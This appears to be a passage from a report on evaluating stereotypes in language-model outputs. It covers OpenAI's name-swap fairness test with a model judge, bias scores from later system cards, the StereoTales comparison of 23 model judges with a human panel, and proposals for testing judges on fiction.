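Eloundou and colleagues' judge did much better than the one in this example, and their net rate gives a way to check this. A judge that doesn't know which reply went to which name should make random mistakes equally often in both directions. These mistakes cancel out in the net rate but still add to the reverse rate. For GPT-4o mini, reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as forward ones. If that ratio also holds for random requests, such mistakes affected at most about two pairs in 10,000.

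The judge's mistakes do not cancel out if they depend on the user's gender. The two biographies of book lovers differed mainly in their pronouns, which showed which reply went to which user. GPT-4o mini's stories had a female main character slightly more often when the user had a female name. If the judge sometimes counts that alone as a harmful stereotype, the measured rate of harmful stereotypes will be too high, particularly for stories. Human raters could settle this by rating a few hundred pairs of stories with the main characters' gender hidden.

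Refusals caused a similar problem. ChatGPT sometimes, by chance, refused a request under one name and answered it under another, and the judge often classified this as a harmful stereotype. The researchers point out that when refusals happen in 1% of cases and stereotypes in 0.1%, averaging out the noise takes a very large number of samples. They removed the refusals and analysed them separately.

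### What changing the user's name misses

For anyone interested in stories, the method's most important gap is that it misses stereotypes that every user receives. If ChatGPT gives both Ashley and Anthony a story about a gentle nurse called Maria and a brilliant surgeon called Daniel, the two replies match and the pair counts as unbiased. The study complements the work on characters but can't replace it, because the net rate could be low even if the stories contained all the patterns that Shieh and colleagues found in stories whose prompts named no identity.

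Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. People from different groups write in different styles and ask about different things, and a chatbot may respond to those cues more strongly than to a name. The study changes only the name and keeps the request fixed, so it cannot measure these effects. It covers English text, two genders, four racial groups and mainly American names. It also stops after one reply, whereas many people work on a story with a chatbot over several rounds.

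Outsiders can't repeat the analysis exactly because the requests are private. But OpenAI published the judge's instructions and the system messages that pass a user's profile to ChatGPT, so other researchers can run the same test on public collections of chats. They could use the custom instructions to state an age, religion or disability, none of which the main study covered.

### The same test in later system cards

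OpenAI said in 2024 that the method had become part of its standard evaluations. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a version that has more than 600 difficult prompts and still uses GPT-4o as the judge. The user gives their name, ChatGPT says hello, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale".

OpenAI chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. It estimates that these prompts are about ten times harder than ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten. The GPT-5.5 system card lists these scores, where lower is better.

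| Model | Published score | Before dividing by ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

GPT-5.5's score is about the same as GPT-5.1's and within the margin of error of the other two, so the table shows no clear improvement across the four models. On the difficult prompts, the net difference between male and female names was about 9 to 13 percentage points.

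Even divided by ten, the scores are around ten times the rate OpenAI found on random requests in 2024, which was under 0.1%. The prompts are different and the name now comes up in the conversation itself, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the newer models are more biased. But the gap does suggest that dividing by ten is too rough to estimate what ordinary users experience, and that the scores are best used to compare models with each other.

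Difficult prompts suit a judge that raises some false alarms, because models fail on them more often and a larger share of the flags will therefore be right. But these prompts were difficult for one particular model, and a newer model may have stopped failing on them and started failing on prompts the test doesn't include. Keeping GPT-4o as the judge makes scores comparable over time, but the published comparison of its judgments with people's used replies by much older models.

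### Twenty-three models and a human panel

The OpenAI judge compared replies, whereas in the *StereoTales* study, Le Jeune and colleagues used models to judge associations, such as the link between low income and basic education. They asked the 23 models that had written the stories the same questions as their British panel. Each model rated all 1,580 associations three times on the panel's five-point scale.

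The average ratings of the models and the panel had a rank correlation of 0.62. The ordinary correlation was 0.64, which means that the models' ratings account for about 41% of the variation in the panel's. Part of the rest is noise because only about eight people rated each association, so even a perfect judge of British opinion would not have reached a correlation of 1.

On average the models' ratings were 0.11 points lower than the panel's, and they used the top rating about a third as often. The gap depended on the subject. Models underrated harm, compared with people, for associations that involved:

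- religion and immigration status
- income, education and employment
- age and marital status
- politics and whether someone lives in a city or the country

The average gaps for these subjects ranged from 0.13 to 0.31 points. The models' ratings were higher than the panel's by 0.12 points for gender and 0.15 points for transgender status. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training, which may have made models more cautious about it than about poverty or old age.

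These gaps are small on a five-point scale, and the smallest (0.13) is hardly more than the models' general leniency. Relative to that leniency, the models were about 0.2 points too lenient on the worst subject and about 0.2 points too strict on gender. Differences of this size would rarely change the verdict on a blatant stereotype, but they could change which borderline ones a developer fixes.

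The comparison also uses the British panel as the standard, so a panel from another country might show different gaps. Le Jeune and colleagues consider the panel's broadly Western values close to what most developers aim for, though they don't treat the panel as a moral authority.

### Whether a model can judge what it also writes

A model that writes stereotypes can still recognise them to some extent. In *StereoTales*, all 23 models wrote harmful associations, yet their ratings broadly followed the panel's. Judging is easier than writing in one respect, because the judge reads a sentence that states the pattern outright, much like a BBQ question, whereas nothing draws a storyteller's attention to the choice of a character's education.

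That advantage disappears when the judge reads stories one at a time, because neither a person nor a machine can tell from one story about a Jewish banker that a model makes its bankers Jewish unusually often. Researchers can avoid this problem by first counting patterns across stories and then asking the judge only about those patterns, as Le Jeune and colleagues did.

Different models have similar weaknesses, which is a harder problem. The 23 models disagreed with one another less than the people on the panel did. Most OpenAI models were harsher and Google's were more lenient, but after Le Jeune and colleagues adjusted for this difference in strictness, models from American, European and Chinese companies had much the same pattern of overrating and underrating. Adding judges from other companies would therefore reduce random errors but leave most of the shared ones.

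Le Jeune and colleagues also found that education, employment and income were among the subjects with the most harmful associations in the stories and among those where the models most underrated the harm. They conclude that asking models to check their own work is a fragile safeguard on these subjects.

Some of this overlap may come from the method, because the panel's ratings determined both which associations counted as harmful and how far the models fell short. If the panel was unusually severe about income, income would have both more harmful associations and a wider gap, even if the models treated it like any other subject. A more direct test would be to compare how leniently a model rates the associations in its own stories with how leniently it rates those that appear only in other models' stories. Le Jeune and colleagues have published the stories and ratings, so other researchers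 could run this test without generating anything new.

### Testing a judge on fiction

Neither study checked a judge against people on full-length stories. OpenAI's raters saw mostly short replies, and the British panel saw statements about patterns. Results on fiction may well be worse. When Muthukumarana and colleagues tried model judges on their bedtime stories, agreement was weak, with a kappa between 0.184 and 0.359. A judge also has to tell whether a story endorses the stereotypes in it, and GPT-4 often mistook a quoted stereotype for the writer's own view, even in replies of a sentence or two.

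Researchers could build a test from sets of stories that use nearly the same words but treat the stereotype differently. In two versions of the railway story, the man behind Edith could sneer at pensioners, but she would fail to buy a ticket in one and buy it in ten seconds in the other. The judge would get credit only if it labelled both versions correctly, as in Yadav and Bhardwaj's test with slurs, so a judge that reacted only to the sneer would score zero.

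The test should also include stories in which a character only happens to match a stereotype, such as an old man who can't read the screen because he has lost his glasses. These stories would measure false alarms on the kind of text a judge will process most often. Reporting the results separately for narration, dialogue and plot would show which stories a researcher can leave to the judge and which a person still needs to read.
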